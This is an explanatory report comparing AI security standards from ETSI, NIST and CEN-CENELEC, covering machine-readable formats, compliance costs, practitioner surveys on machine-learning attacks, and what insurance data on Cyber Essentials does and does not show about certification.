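NIST already publishes SP 800-53 in OSCAL, a machine-readable format. Suppose a hospital group decides to scan its AI systems after every round of fine-tuning instead of monthly. If its security plans were in OSCAL, a program could find every system whose plan still has the old interval under RA-05. A hospital with one triage model would gain little from this and could use a spreadsheet. The plan also doesn't show whether anyone ran the scan.

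ETSI's authoritative version of a standard is a PDF, so a company that wants to track all 72 provisions of EN 304 223 in its own software may have to extract them first. ETSI could save many companies this work by publishing the provisions as an OSCAL catalogue, using their existing numbers as identifiers.

NIST discussed the usability of its Cyber AI Profile in an online session on 12 May 2026. Commenters had asked for a machine-readable version that they could sort, filter and give to a language model. NIST presented five layouts and preferred a workbook with one sheet for each focus area and another that combines them. A hospital that only wants to secure its own AI could then use just the Secure sheet.

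NIST classed all five layouts as machine-readable, including one that uses a single cell for everything about an outcome in a given focus area. A program can open such a file but would have to separate the advice from the references itself. NIST's preferred layout puts them in separate columns. NIST demonstrated sorting with a sheet arranged by priority, although two weeks earlier it had proposed dropping the priorities.

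NIST also asked whether individual entries should name specific roles, such as developers, deployers and end users, and said it preferred to name them. This would let the hospital filter for its own duties, which ETSI's scenarios do not allow. Ruzzi, a security practitioner quoted in ClearanceJobs' *NIST releases new AI cybersecurity framework and its just the beginning* (2025), considers the draft good guidance for people new to AI security, but wants a better explanation of when each point applies, since most are phrased as possibilities. Naming roles would only partly meet this criticism, because the hospital would have a shorter list but would still have to decide which points on it apply.

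### What access and compliance cost

ETSI and NIST charge nothing for their texts, whereas the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's 57-page draft, prEN 18282, costs €149.80 as a PDF.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, and its reasoning does not extend to drafts without legal effects. A hospital that wants to prepare with the draft standard prEN 18282 before the Commission cites it may therefore still have to pay for it.

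Staff time costs far more than the standard itself. If an employee who costs €50 an hour spends two working weeks on the standard, that time costs €4,000, about 27 times the price of the PDF.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A small firm could pay a much larger share, because some of the work is the same for any system. If the full cost applied to a €30,000 product, it would be 30% to 48% of the product's value. A supporting study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which would be too expensive for many small firms.

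These figures cover the whole Act, not only security, and they predate the standards and the widespread use of language models. They are useful mainly as a warning that an average can hide the burden on small firms. The Commission could get better figures by paying a few dozen small providers to record their hours while they try out prEN 18282.

### What practitioners know and do

The figures on evasion and poisoning in ENISA's framework come from a survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24 of them had seen someone get around an AI system's intended operation. Of the 24, only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four ordinary attacks such as botnets, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

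Even these five cases may not all have been attacks. Three involved evasion, and in two of those the participant doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. In the most detailed poisoning case, a partner company's employees who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the work.

Only 28.7% of the participants said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and those who did tended to worry more about them. Participants who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach the training data. Some people at the hospital might say the same, forgetting that outside doctors write some of the letters. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and some people declined because they felt they knew too little. Practitioners in general may therefore have known even less.

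Later research describes similar problems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reviews studies in which practitioners knew little about machine-learning security, and even those aware of the risks struggled to evaluate their own systems. It attributes much of this to a lack of university training. It also warns that people who treat AI security as ordinary IT security may trust familiar defences too much. Anyone who applies NIST's existing controls without the AI guidance runs this risk. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 28 organisations, in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems.

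DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has the best recent figures on adoption, based on fieldwork in Britain between August and December 2025. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for the risks, or about 7% of all businesses. The 24% understates the readiness of businesses already using AI, because a company that is still considering it has little to secure yet. However, Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that a third of the same group had no plans to introduce such practices.

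DSIT also asked businesses where they look for advice. Only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, while 27% named outside consultants or IT providers. If small firms rarely consult official bodies, few are likely to find TR 104 128 on their own. ETSI and DSIT might reach more of them by training the consultants, who could then advise their clients on matters such as chatbot permissions.

Small firms also seldom review the security risks from their immediate suppliers. Only 12% of businesses with fewer than ten employees did so, compared with 48% of large businesses. When a business buys a chatbot, that review is one of the few protections it controls. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports interviews with 21 decision-makers at small and medium-sized businesses about what influences their security choices. The sample is too small to estimate how common each barrier is, but interviews are a reasonable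 way to find barriers that a survey designer might not have thought of.

Professional security staff are adopting AI much faster. FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports on a global survey by the training company SANS Institute, in which the share of IT and security professionals using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in one year. Governance had not kept pace. These respondents use AI for defence, so the figures are weak evidence about the security of a shop's chatbot.

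### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

No study appears to have compared breaches at organisations that follow an AI security standard with breaches at similar ones that do not. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 only in December 2025, and NIST and CEN-CENELEC have not finished their texts. Some of the best evidence from ordinary cybersecurity concerns Cyber Essentials, a British government certificate that covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. An outside body checks the organisation's self-assessment for the basic certificate, and testers also examine its systems for Cyber Essentials Plus.

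DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 insurance data in which organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. In a speech published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, gave a newer figure of 92% and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

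The figures are encouraging, but they do not prove that certification helps, because careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. In the invented example below, all of the certified firms and 20% of the uncertified firms are careful. The percentages below are the share of firms that make a claim each year.

| | If the certificate has no effect | If it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
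| Careful firms with a certificate | 1% | 1% |
| Careful firms without one | 1% | 2% |
| Careless firms without one | 6% | 5.75% |
| All firms without one | 5% | 5% |
| Difference an insurer would see | 80% fewer claims | 80% fewer claims |

An insurer that knew only who had a certificate could not tell the two cases apart. Selection seems to matter in practice. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, so the holders are an unusual group. Many told DSIT that they would very probably have introduced the controls anyway, and DSIT suggests that they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure".

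In DSIT's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 35% gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. These companies certified to meet an outside requirement, so their results should depend less on how careful they already were. Insurers could publish this group's claims separately, but that would still not prove whether certification reduces claims, because companies that win government contracts may be better run than others.

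Insurers could also measure the effect of the controls separately from that of the certificate. In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, 24% of businesses said they had controls in all five areas, but only 5% held the certificate. If uncertified businesses with all five made as few claims as certified ones, the certificate itself would add little. The strongest test would be for the government to offer free certification to a randomly chosen half of a group of interested firms, then compare the claims of the two halves.

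A 2015 laboratory study by Such and colleagues, cited by DSIT, avoids the selection problem. It found that the Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, and that none were mitigated without them. The controls may stop a smaller share of actual attacks, because attackers can concentrate on the remaining 1% and real organisations make mistakes in applying controls. Many attacks also start by deceiving people. Phishing affected 93% of the British businesses that were victims of cyber crime in the 2025/2026 survey. Overall, the controls very likely prevent some breaches, but probably fewer than the insurance figures suggest.

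### Box-ticking and the value of a baseline

Certification schemes can reward paperwork. *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (CFOtech UK, 2026) quotes security specialists who questioned, after DSIT published the breaches survey, whether the government's approach matched the scale of AI-driven threats. The article describes a continued emphasis on policy documents, training and certification.

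DSIT's evaluation partly supports this criticism. It included 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials technical controls. An organisation can evidently have a certified management system and still lack basic protections. The same could be true of a vendor that shows a hospital an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since that standard covers the management of AI in much the same way.

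The same finding supports having a technical baseline. Cyber Essentials assesses specific protections, so an assessor can notice that updates are missing even if the organisation has a good policy on updates. Many criminals look for easy targets, and a modest set of controls can deter them. Certification may also lead to further work, since 76% of the certificate holders said they had taken preventive measures beyond the five controls, though some of them would probably have done so anyway.

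The parts of EN 304 223 that resemble Cyber Essentials, such as access control and security updates, should bring similar benefits. The benefit of the rest is harder to predict, because no update removes prompt injection and many of the provisions leave the choice of measures to the organisation. A hospital with little time should therefore make sure it has the ordinary controls first, then limit what the triage model can open and change.

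Counts of detected attacks can also mislead anyone evaluating an AI standard, because organisations that adopt it may get better at detecting them. In DSIT's evaluation, 64% of certificate holders agreed that certification made them better able to identify a common attack. If the hospital starts analysing its logs, it may report more attempted prompt injections than a neighbouring hospital that never looks. Insurance claims and delayed treatments are better measures because they depend less on how hard an organisation searches. Insurers and health authorities could start recording now which provisions of EN 304 223 an organisation had in place when an incident occurred. If they wait until most organisations have adopted the standard, few non-adopters will remain for comparison.
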